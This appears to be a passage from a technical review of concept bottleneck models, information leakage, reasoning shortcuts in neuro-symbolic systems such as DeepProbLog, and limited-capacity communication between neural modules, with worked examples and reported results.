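Almudévar and colleagues conclude that the standard design never had a real bottleneck, and they trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains each representation to be *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information about its concept, but not to be *minimal*, meaning that it contains only that information. A representation could even encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

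Their alternative, the *minimal concept bottleneck model*, adds a penalty on

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

where Z_j is the representation of concept C_j, and X is the photograph. This is the information the photograph gives about the representation once the concept is known. If it is zero, nobody can tell one black-billed bird from another by the "black bill" score.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, so training uses a substitute. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is then half the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target. For a black-billed bird, an output of 3 gives no penalty, 3.4 gives a penalty of 0.08, and 5 gives a penalty of 2.

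The noise limits how much information small deviations can convey. If outputs typically stray from the target by 0.4, each score can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 0.4²), or about 0.11 bits, of extra information, compared with the 7 bits that fit into 128 levels of "yes". Across 112 scores, this could still add up to about 12 bits, enough to identify a species, so the weight on the penalty, γ, matters a great deal.

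Almudévar and colleagues tested the design on five datasets. They left some known properties off the concept list and trained classifiers to recover them from the representations. In the table, "Leaked" is the share of uncertainty about these unlisted properties that the representations removed beyond what the true concepts already revealed. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with simple objects, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and CUB is the bird dataset.

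| Model | Shapes3D: leaked | Shapes3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leaked | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CUB: leaked | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept training | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 100% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
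| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The most striking result is on Shapes3D, where the task was to name the object's shape and the listed concepts barely help. The standard bottleneck model was still right every time, so its concept scores must have contained information beyond those concepts. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell to 30.1%. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard such a fall as a defect, since the lost accuracy came from information that the scores should not have contained.

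Some of the leaked information was not useful. The orientation of the Shapes3D scenes is unrelated to the shape, but the standard model's representations removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, while those of the minimal models removed none. The energy-based design, which had almost no leakage in *Measuring What Matters*, retained 47.1% of the task-related information here, slightly more than the network with no concept training.

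The penalty reduced leakage much less on real photographs. For CIFAR-10, the strong version lowered leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy dropped by 3.3 percentage points. For bird photographs, the reduction was about as large as the variation between training runs, though concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult when images vary a lot.

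In standard models, correcting several concepts by hand could increase the error, because overwriting a concept's score also destroyed the extra information that the label predictor relied on. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most when people corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs on which every model leaked little, the designs responded almost identically to corrections.

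Choosing γ is awkward because the designer of a real system has no labels for the properties missing from the list and can't calculate the leaked share. Almudévar and colleagues suggest substitute measures that need only the concepts and their representations. One checks whether the representations correlate with each other more than the true concepts do. Its rank correlation with measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90 across the five datasets, which is good enough for comparing models but doesn't guarantee that a given model has no leaks.

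### Hard concepts

A blunter remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor, so that the 128 levels of "yes" in the earlier example become a single value. Researchers call concepts with rounded scores *hard*, as opposed to soft.

Rounding concept values to yes or no removes their fine gradations, but the combination of answers can still leak information. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, so an encoder could give each of 200 species its own combination, even if that made some answers wrong. Makonnen and colleagues note that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage through hard concepts too, although it was weaker. Training the encoder and label predictor independently removes most of the incentive, because errors in the final answer never affect the encoder. It usually lowers accuracy, since the two can't adapt to each other.

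Rounding also throws away information that is perfectly legitimate. A score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both become "yes", although the first is hardly better than a guess. Some newer designs make up for this by modelling how concepts occur together, so that a clearly visible black wing can help to settle a doubtful black bill. Almudévar and colleagues tested two of them:

| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
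|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, soft concepts | 100% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Hard concepts, each predicted from earlier ones | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Hard concepts, predicted as a correlated group | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 91.8% |

On the three photograph datasets, the loss ranged from zero on AwA2 to 11.5 points on CIFAR-10. On Shapes3D it was 70.3 points, which left both hard designs almost level with the strongly penalized minimal model. Rounding and the penalty are quite different methods, so their agreement suggests that the concepts can support only about 30%.

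The representations inside these hard models leaked about as much as those of the standard model. This leakage is less of a concern in the hard models because their label predictor receives only the rounded values. An auditor should read those values, since only they can affect the answer.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against eliminating leakage because a model without it cannot distinguish two species that share every listed concept. He thinks designers should control where the model stores the extra information and ensure that it remains after someone corrects a concept.

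In a model with one number per concept, the exact value of a concept score can also encode the species, and editing the score erases that information. If a birdwatcher changes the "black bill" score from 130 to 255, the concept is still right but the species code is lost. A side channel of unnamed numbers avoids this problem, but the label predictor may then rely on the side channel, so the correction may not change its prediction.

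He calls leakage *benign* if it avoids both failures. His definition splits each concept's representation Ĉ_i into a part C̄_i that people change when they intervene, and a residual R_i that they leave alone. R stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except this one". Benign leakage meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything that the photograph reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. For the two lookalike species, this is 1 bit.
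- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). The part that people change is as informative about the answer as the true concept. If the residual held a second copy of the bill colour, the left side would fall to zero, and correcting the bill would add nothing.

To encourage this, he adds a loss for full intervention. For every training example, the procedure sets all the concepts to their correct values, leaves the residuals as the encoder produced them, and measures the error in the answer:

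L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

He proves that minimising L_int achieves sufficiency under standard assumptions. The proof also assumes localisation. He hypothesises that localisation occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading the bill colour from the place where training always supplies it is simpler than storing another copy elsewhere.

His main test used the bird dataset with only 22 of the 112 concepts, and compared an independent bottleneck with a hybrid trained with L_int that had 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 scores. Before any correction, the hybrid identified 73.3% of the species, against 47.6% for the independent model. Its concept scores were almost as good. A bird with a given concept scored higher on that concept than a bird without it 93.7% of the time in the hybrid, and 93.9% of the time in the independent model.

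The hybrid also responded well to corrections, whereas large hybrids trained without L_int hardly responded when the concept list was incomplete. Adding L_int also made several other leaky designs respond well to corrections. Setting 22 neurons by hand during training made even an otherwise opaque network correctable, with no loss that tied those neurons to concepts. The neurons came to track their concepts moderately well, at 80.8% on the same measure. Adding L_int to a concept embedding model increased its training time by about 10%.

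These results show that a model can leak information and still be correctable. They probably overstate the benefit on birds, where each correction gives away part of the species code. But Espinosa Zarlenga saw the same pattern on three other datasets for designs that keep their extra information during a correction. Models that store the extra information in the scores themselves were exceptions, which supports his explanation. When given only nine of the 85 animal concepts, they started out more accurate than the independent model, then became less accurate as people corrected them.

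He also tested whether the hybrid uses concepts in the same way as the independent model, which has no leaks. Both label predictors are linear, so he compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models from different training runs shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He suggests that if people call the independent model interpretable, they should say the same of the hybrid.

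The five largest weights may not decide the outcome. Five weights of 2 add up to 10, but 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25. The comparison shows that the hybrid treats the named concepts sensibly, but it can't measure how much the unnamed numbers contribute. The gain of 25.7 points in accuracy suggests that they contribute a lot.

### Reconstructing the answer

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that people can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores, but argues that this is true of every model with an incomplete concept list, leaky or not. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful.

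The reply is right about explaining the species but less convincing about predicting the model's behavior. A strict model can't distinguish the two lookalike species, and anyone who reads its messages knows this in advance. The hybrid will usually identify the right one, but it can give different answers for two photographs with identical concept scores, and no readable message explains the difference.

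A side channel limits how thoroughly the label predictor can be checked. With 22 hard concepts and no side channel, the predictor has at most 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible inputs. A computer can try them all and establish, for instance, that the model never names a certain species when "black bill" is absent. If a side channel adds 500 unnamed numbers to the inputs, trying every combination is impossible. An auditor would have to use tools for verifying neural networks or test only a sample.

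He also concedes that leakage may severely weaken interventions when the data differ from the training data, and that it may help the label predictor exploit accidental correlations. He says that such shortcuts affect neural networks in general, so he doesn't try to refute these concerns. His experiments drew training and test images from the same datasets and did not measure this risk.

Leakage is a serious problem for a design promoted for letting people correct its concepts by hand. Suppose that most of the severe knees in the training data came from one hospital, which prints a label on its films. The hybrid's unnamed numbers might encode the label. Training with L_int would not discourage this if the label still helped to predict the grade after all the concepts were correct. At another hospital that prints a similar label on every film, the model could then overstate the severity even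 after a radiologist had corrected every concept. In a model with hard concepts and no side channel, the label could not affect the answer once the concepts were correct.

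## Neural networks inside a logic program, and concepts that take on the wrong meaning

Leaked information affects a model's answer only if something downstream can decode it. The label predictor of a concept bottleneck model can learn to do this, but a program with fixed rules can't. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) presents a language of the same name in which people write such a program to compute the answer from a neural network's outputs. The network can still learn concepts that mean something other than their names.

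### A logic program with uncertain facts

A logic program consists of facts and rules. DeepProbLog extends an older language, ProbLog, in which each fact has a probability. In a standard example, there is a burglary with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and she calls if it sounds and she hears it. ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false facts in which Mary calls. The alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so Mary calls with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.

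DeepProbLog adds the *neural predicate*, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. To read a handwritten digit, the network takes an image and outputs ten probabilities that sum to 1, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A single rule then defines addition:

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.`

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z is A + B. The program never receives the images, only twenty named probabilities for the two digits. These probabilities are therefore the complete interface, and people can read both them and the rules.

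Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

- First image: 0 with probability 0.8, 1 with probability 0.2
- Second image: 0 with probability 0.3, 1 with probability 0.7

The sum can be 1 in two ways:

- 0 + 1: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- 1 + 0: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The program adds these to get a probability of 0.62 that the sum is 1. In the same way, it computes a probability of 0.24 for a sum of 0 and 0.14 for a sum of 2.

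### How training passes through the rules

Each training example consists of two images and their sum. Nobody labels the individual digits. Suppose the correct sum in the example above is 1, and write p₀ and p₁ for the first image's probabilities of being 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ for the second's. The probability of the correct answer is

P(sum = 1) = p₀q₁ + p₁q₀

A small increase in p₀ raises this by 0.7 times as much, and the same increase in p₁ by only 0.3 times as much. The program computes these slopes and passes them back to the network, whose weights are then adjusted by ordinary neural network training. Here, training would make the network more inclined to read the first image as 0. The network passes only probabilities to the program and gets only slopes back, so neither depends on how the other works internally.

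*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the language, explains why probability suits this purpose. It gives training a clear goal, making the correct answers as probable as possible, and it varies smoothly, unlike true and false. Because the rules handle the arithmetic, the trained digit reader also works on multi-digit numbers without further training.

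The logic program can learn its own probabilities while the neural network trains. In one example, a player tosses two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The system receives images of the coins, and the only label is whether the player won. From this it has to learn to recognise heads and estimate the share of red balls.

### The cost of exact inference

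Computing the exact probability of an answer means summing over all the combinations of digits that give it. Adding two one-digit numbers involves 100 possible combinations, adding two two-digit numbers involves 10,000, and adding two four-digit numbers involves 100 million. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

DeepProbLog reduces the work by turning the relevant rules into a logical formula and compiling it into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit computes shared parts once instead of repeating them for every combination. This helps a great deal when the problem has a regular structure, but some formulas have no small circuit.

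Another option is to approximate. Scallop, a language that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps only the k most probable ways of deriving each result. With k = 1, the sum in the example would have a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.62. The error is small when the network is confident, but it can be large early in training. If the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, a sum of 9 has ten derivations with a probability of 0.01 each, so keeping only three discards 70% of the total probability.

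*DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) presents a software framework that aims to reduce computation time. It compiles several neuro-symbolic languages into the same kind of circuit and runs it on a graphics processor alongside the neural network. The table gives the average time to evaluate one addition query, in milliseconds.

| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
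|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.43 | 0.15 |
| 4 | no figure | 196 | 54 |

For three-digit numbers, DeepLog on a graphics processor is nearly 900 times as fast as DeepProbLog. But DeepLog's running time rises about 355-fold from three-digit to four-digit numbers, so faster hardware delays the exponential growth without removing it.

DeepLog also labels each module's inputs and outputs with what they represent, such as the probability that a certain statement is true. The software uses these labels to connect modules and to detect mismatches at run time. This checks the form of a message, but it can't establish that the output labelled "this is a 3" is high for images of a 3.

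### What the rules guarantee

In DeepProbLog, an answer that contradicts the rules has a probability of exactly zero. Not all systems of this type are as strict. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, compare it with three others:

- *Semantic Loss* turns the rules into a penalty during training. Afterwards the network answers alone, so it may break the rules on new inputs.
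- *Logic Tensor Networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This avoids summing over every combination, but the softened rules may differ from the originals.
- *Abductive Learning* works backwards from the correct answer. It finds the concept values nearest to the network's guess that would explain the answer, and trains the network on those.

Even the strict guarantee does not cover whether the network's concepts match the world. This is the *symbol grounding* problem, the question of how a symbol such as "pedestrian" comes to stand for actual pedestrians. Programmers ordinarily decide what a variable means, but in DeepProbLog they choose only the name, and training determines what the network uses it for.

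### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still satisfies the rules and gives correct answers. The exclusive-or function shows how one arises. It takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose a network reads images of handwritten 0s and 1s, a program computes the exclusive-or, and training supplies only the correct result. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every answer right, because swapping both bits never changes whether they differ:

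| Images | Correct answer | Swapped reading | Answer from swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

These four rows cover every possible case, so more training data would not help. The correct network and the swapped one have the same loss, so chance factors such as the random starting weights determine which one training produces.

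The same thing can happen in driving. Suppose a system processes dashcam images and has a rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should. The car also stops correctly if the network labels both as red lights.

Agents that learn from rewards have similar problems. In one game, the agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then go to a door, all while avoiding lava. The rules treat the two objects alike, so the system may learn to call the gem a pickaxe and the pickaxe a gem. According to Marconato and colleagues, the tasks that researchers commonly use for such agents have an extremely high number of shortcuts. These shortcuts are harmless as long as the task stays the same.

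### Counting the shortcuts

The formal definition compares the true concepts with the ones the network reports. Let c be a combination of true concept values, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Let α(c) be the combination that the network reports when c is true, and β the rules that turn concepts into an answer. In the simplest case, in which the network always reports the same thing for the same c, α is a reasoning shortcut if:

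1. α(c) ≠ c for at least one combination.
2. The network is capable of learning α.
3. β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data.

The general definition also covers networks that spread their probability over several combinations.

A 2023 theorem, which Marconato and colleagues restate, gives the number of simple shortcuts. If each input has definite concept values and these determine the answer, there is one shortcut for each mapping α that satisfies the second and third conditions, except the correct mapping.

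If the network can learn any mapping and the training data contain every combination, the count is easy to work out. When M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can report any of the M for each of them, which gives Mᴹ possibilities. These numbers multiply across answers:

- **Exclusive-or:** two combinations give 0 and two give 1, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts.
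- **Driving with two concepts:** one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts.
- **Driving with a green light:** if "go" also requires a green light, one combination means "go" and seven mean "stop". There are 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings, and all but one are shortcuts.

Most of these mappings are haphazard, and a real network may be unlikely to learn them. The count measures how loosely the rules constrain the mapping, but not how likely a network is to learn a shortcut.

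All four kinds of system described above have the same simple shortcuts, because their rules give the same answers once the concepts are certain. So switching from DeepProbLog to Logic Tensor Networks doesn't help avoid them.

### When only the intended meaning fits

The surest way to keep concepts from taking on the wrong meaning is for each answer to come from only one combination of concepts. If the program takes two bits, c₁ and c₂, and returns 2c₁ + c₂, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the answer determines both bits. If it returns "c₁ or c₂", three combinations give the same answer and the network can confuse them. Few useful tasks are like the first, since there are usually far more combinations of concepts than answers.

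Restricting the network is more practical. In the exclusive-or task, a network that receives both images at once can learn any of the 15 shortcuts. If it processes each image separately, only the full swap remains.

For addition, reading the digits separately can remove every shortcut. Two images of a 3 add up to 6, and since the same network reads both, it must label each one 3. Identical pairs of the other digits settle their meanings the same way. A 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues gives the general condition that k copies of one concept must never give the same answer as k copies of another. Exclusive-or fails this condition because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0.

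Under this condition, a low error rate on answers guarantees a low error rate on concepts, but the guarantee is loose. The bound on concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the answer error. For two images (k = 2), cutting the answer error from 1% to 0.01% lowers the bound only tenfold. The number of examples the theory requires also grows quickly with k.

Even addition has shortcuts if the training data contain too few different sums. Suppose the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first fixes the meaning of 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and 3 then fixes 2.

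Another theorem covers networks that spread probability over several possible concepts. If the count of simple shortcuts is zero, every system that fits the training data perfectly has learned the intended concepts, as long as the system can't produce a certain answer by spreading probability over concepts that imply different answers. DeepProbLog meets this requirement. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so in practice a zero count removes the ambiguity, but the system can still make ordinary errors.

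### How accurate answers hide inaccurate concepts

MNIST-Half, a standard test for shortcuts, uses images of the digits 0 to 4, and its training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, note that three ways of reading the digits fit these sums, but only one is correct. One wrong reading takes 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

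The table shows how such shortcuts affect accuracy. The figures follow from the rules, assuming that all training cases are equally common and that the network makes no other mistakes.

| Task | What the network learns | Correct answers | Correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 and 1 swapped | 100% | 0% |
| Addition, two sums only | 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3, 5 as 6 | 100% | 0% |
| MNIST-Half | 2 as 3, 3 as 2, 4 as 3 | 100% | 50% |
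| Driving with two concepts | Pedestrian and red light swapped | 100% | 50% |

Marconato and colleagues cite nine papers in which systems learned shortcuts under standard training, starting with the original DeepProbLog paper. They say it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications, where people rarely have the concept labels needed to detect them.

The errors become visible when the task changes. The MNIST-Half network above would add 3 and 4 and get 5. In the driving case, suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may go through a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network has swapped the two concepts, the ambulance stops for red lights but does not stop for pedestrians.

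Shortcuts undermine all three parts of assessability, even though the program is readable and nothing bypasses the interface:

- **Checking:** a proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true holds for the reported concept, and not necessarily for people in the road.
- **Tracing:** the car stops for a pedestrian, and the record gives a red light as the reason.
- **Correcting:** fixing one concept can make a correct answer wrong. If the images show 0 and 1, the swapped network reports 1 and 0, and the exclusive-or is correctly 1. If a person corrects only the first bit, the program receives 0 and 0 and returns 0.

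In a shortcut, unlike in leakage, the message contains no extra information but has the wrong meaning. In the exclusive-or swap, the reported bits add no information to the true bits, so a leakage test that measures added information would give zero. Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 limits leakage but doesn't correct the swap, because the swapped values are already 0 and 1.

### Remedies

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the mappings the network can learn. Each remedy changes at least one of these.

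**Labelling the concepts** is the most direct remedy. In the exclusive-or task, if the network reads each image separately, training on a few labelled images of 0 and 1 penalizes swapping them. But a network that processes the whole scene at once could fit the labelled combinations and still misread others, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. Large pretrained models could supply the labels with little human effort, though they sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

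One variant needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, which it uses as prototypes. The network classifies an input by how close it is to each prototype. This works if examples of a concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation.

Training on several tasks at once adds rules that the same concepts have to satisfy, but whether this removes every shortcut depends on the tasks. For the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, Marconato and colleagues show that a shortcut remains when the network must also tell whether the first digit is larger than the second. Asking for the product as well as the sum also leaves a shortcut, although they claim it leaves only the intended digits. A network that swaps 4 with 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, because neither depends on the order of the digits. Using all three tasks together does rule out every alternative. Shortcuts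 are easy to miss even in an example with four digits, which is a good reason to have a computer check for them.

**Reconstruction** requires a second network to recreate the input from the concepts. This discourages mappings that merge different things, so it would penalise both MNIST-Half shortcuts, which give two different digits the same name. It doesn't prevent the concepts for two digits from being swapped, since the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is 1. Reconstruction is also difficult for dashcam images, where a pedestrian is only a small part of a complicated scene.

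Takemura and Inoue change how rules connect to network outputs. They encode the logic program as a matrix, tie each network output to one logical statement, and report that this greatly reduces shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. They also examine another kind of failure, in which a network satisfies a rule by avoiding its condition. They remove all the labels for 6 and add the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and then it never learns what a 6 looks like.

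Any improvement in their MNIST-Half result could come from the encoded rules rather than the matrix method, because the rules themselves exclude the shortcuts. Their rule for a sum of 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second to be a 3, whereas ordinary addition would also allow 3 + 2 or 1 + 4.

The evidence that shortcuts can be removed is weakest for realistic images. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels and prototypes removed every shortcut in the digit tasks and in two sets of visual logic puzzles. On the dashcam dataset BDD-OIA, researchers had tested four remedies, including these two, and none removed every shortcut.

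### Showing which concepts are uncertain

If shortcuts remain, a system can still indicate which concepts may have the wrong meaning. *bears* trains several networks and encourages them to solve the task with different concept meanings. One may label pedestrians as red lights, while another does the reverse. Averaging their outputs gives an uncertain result for those two concepts and a confident one for green lights, on which they agree. Five to ten networks are usually enough. People can then focus their labelling on the uncertain concepts, which removes shortcuts with fewer labels.

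Many systems pass too little information between the network and the program to express this uncertainty. In the exclusive-or task, suppose the images show 1 and 0. A system that accounts for the swap should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of 0.5 each. Both give the answer 1, so the answer is certain even though the bits are not. If the interface carries a separate probability for each bit, it can at best send 0.5 for each. The program then treats the bits as independent and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, so the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.5.

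Such a system cannot both predict the answer accurately and express its uncertainty about the concepts, and training rewards accuracy. Bears avoids this problem by averaging whole combinations of concept values. NeSyDM, a newer design, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later values can depend on earlier ones. Neither method corrects the concepts, and a confident output is reassuring only if the method has found all the important alternatives.

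### Shortcuts as symmetries of the rules

The exclusive-or swap works because exchanging 0 and 1 leaves the rule unchanged. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) build on this idea of symmetry in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* to check for shortcuts before training. They treat each concept's meaning as an unknown and test whether the rules have exactly one solution.

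In the paper's first example, four network outputs have to stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, with each digit used once. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments fit, because each pair can be reversed without affecting the other, and the pairs can also trade places. If the second output is fixed as 1, the third has to be 2 and only the order of the first and last remains open, which leaves two assignments, not the four that the paper gives.

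Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended meaning is the only one-to-one solution, then swapping any two concept values in it must break a rule. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so testing swaps alone can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Every swap of two values breaks a rule, but the rules still allow two shortcuts: 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1.

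Their algorithm therefore searches for complete alternative assignments. If it finds any, a repair procedure adds rules one at a time until only the intended assignment is left, in at most as many steps as there were alternatives. The search can be very slow for large problems. Deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and finding the smallest repair is also hard. Another tool, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts instead of searching for each one, but it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

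The theory mostly considers one-to-one assignments, in which no two outputs have the same meaning, though the algorithm can also search for others. In MNIST-Half, one shortcut maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and the other maps both 1 and 3 to 1. A search restricted to one-to-one assignments would find only the intended meaning, so the task would appear safe even though a network could learn either shortcut.

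## Neural modules that share a narrow channel

Some designs divide a neural network into modules and limit how much information the modules can exchange. The modules are learned, so people specify only the channel between them. The messages are unnamed and get their meaning from training, whereas in a reasoning shortcut, a named concept takes on the wrong meaning.

The idea comes from global workspace theory, psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialized processes that run in parallel and mostly independently. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processes can access.

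### A workspace with a few slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) turned global workspace theory into a network design in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. They illustrate it with a car in which one module tracks the lane markings, another steers, and others raise an alert at a loud noise or a child in the street. These modules can follow their routines most of the time, but an alert has to reach all of them at once.

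The forerunner of this design was *recurrent independent mechanisms*, which a team with some of the same members introduced in 2019. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Recurrent independent mechanisms divide that state among several modules, which compete for the new input at each step. Only the winners update their states, and the modules then exchange information through links between pairs.

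The shared workspace replaces those links with a few slots, each holding a list of numbers. Information passes through them in two stages:

- **Writing.** Each slot produces a *query*, which works like a search term. Each module produces a *key*, which works like a label, and a *value*, which is the content it offers. The better a module's key matches the slot's query, the larger the share of its value in the mixture that the slot takes in. The slot blends this mixture with its earlier contents.
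- **Broadcasting.** The modules now produce the queries, and the slots produce the keys and values. Each module adds the resulting mixture to its own state.

This way of matching queries to keys is called *attention*. If q is a slot's query, kᵢ is module i's key and both have d numbers, then module i's share is

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Suppose the scaled matches are 3 for the noise alert, 1 for the lane tracker and 0 for the radio. The slot then takes 84% of its new content from the alert, 11% from the lane tracker and 4% from the radio. In a stricter version, only the modules with the best matches can write to the slot. If only one module can write, all the new content comes from the alert.

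A workspace also saves computation. Linking 100 modules in pairs requires 100 × 100 = 10,000 matches, while writing to eight slots and reading from them requires 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600.

The design limits the number of slots, which is not the same as limiting the number of bits. In a language experiment, Goyal and colleagues used four modules with 256 numbers each and two slots with 1,024 numbers each. At each position in the text, the workspace could hold twice as many numbers as the four modules combined. Competition restricts which modules write, but at these sizes a winning module has room to pass on its whole state.

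### Messages from a codebook

*Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) limits what each message can contain. The modules share a *codebook*, a list of number patterns that the network learns during training. The system cuts each message into segments, replaces each segment with the nearest pattern in the codebook, and joins the results.

Suppose a codebook has four patterns: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The message (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7) has two segments. The nearest pattern to (0.9, 0.2) is (1, 0), and the nearest to (0.1, 0.7) is (0, 1), so the receiving module gets (1, 0, 0, 1). If noise changes the 0.9 to 0.8, the receiving module still gets (1, 0, 0, 1).

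That stability makes training difficult, because training relies on small changes having small effects. Liu and colleagues therefore pass the gradients back to the sending module as if the message had not been replaced by a code. Two extra losses pull the codes and messages towards each other.

The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry, measured as the mutual information between what goes in (A) and what comes out (B):

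C = max I(A; B)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the inputs. For a channel that makes no errors, it is log₂ of the number of possible messages. With L codes in the book and G segments in a message, there are Lᴳ possible messages, so

C = G log₂ L

A message of 256 numbers, each 32 bits long, can hold 8,192 bits. If the system splits the message into eight segments and replaces each with one of 512 codebook entries, the capacity falls to 8 × 9 = 72 bits. Doubling the size of the codebook would add only 8 bits, while doubling the number of segments would add 72.

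The architecture enforces this limit, so training cannot raise a message's capacity above 72 bits. But the limit applies to each message separately, so a module could receive 36,000 bits over 500 steps. Some versions also restrict only part of the communication. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Liu and colleagues applied the codebook only to the last two layers, so the earlier layers could still exchange unrestricted numbers.

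### Tests from 2021

Both teams expected a narrow channel to improve performance in unfamiliar situations. Their networks were small by today's standards. For example, the models that Goyal and colleagues trained to generate rows of handwritten digits had fewer than 2 million parameters.

The clearest evidence that the number of slots matters comes from a test with bouncing balls. The network had to predict the balls' next positions and was also scored on how well it kept different balls in different modules. In the baseline, the modules communicated in pairs.

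| Slots in the workspace | Separation of balls (higher is better) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

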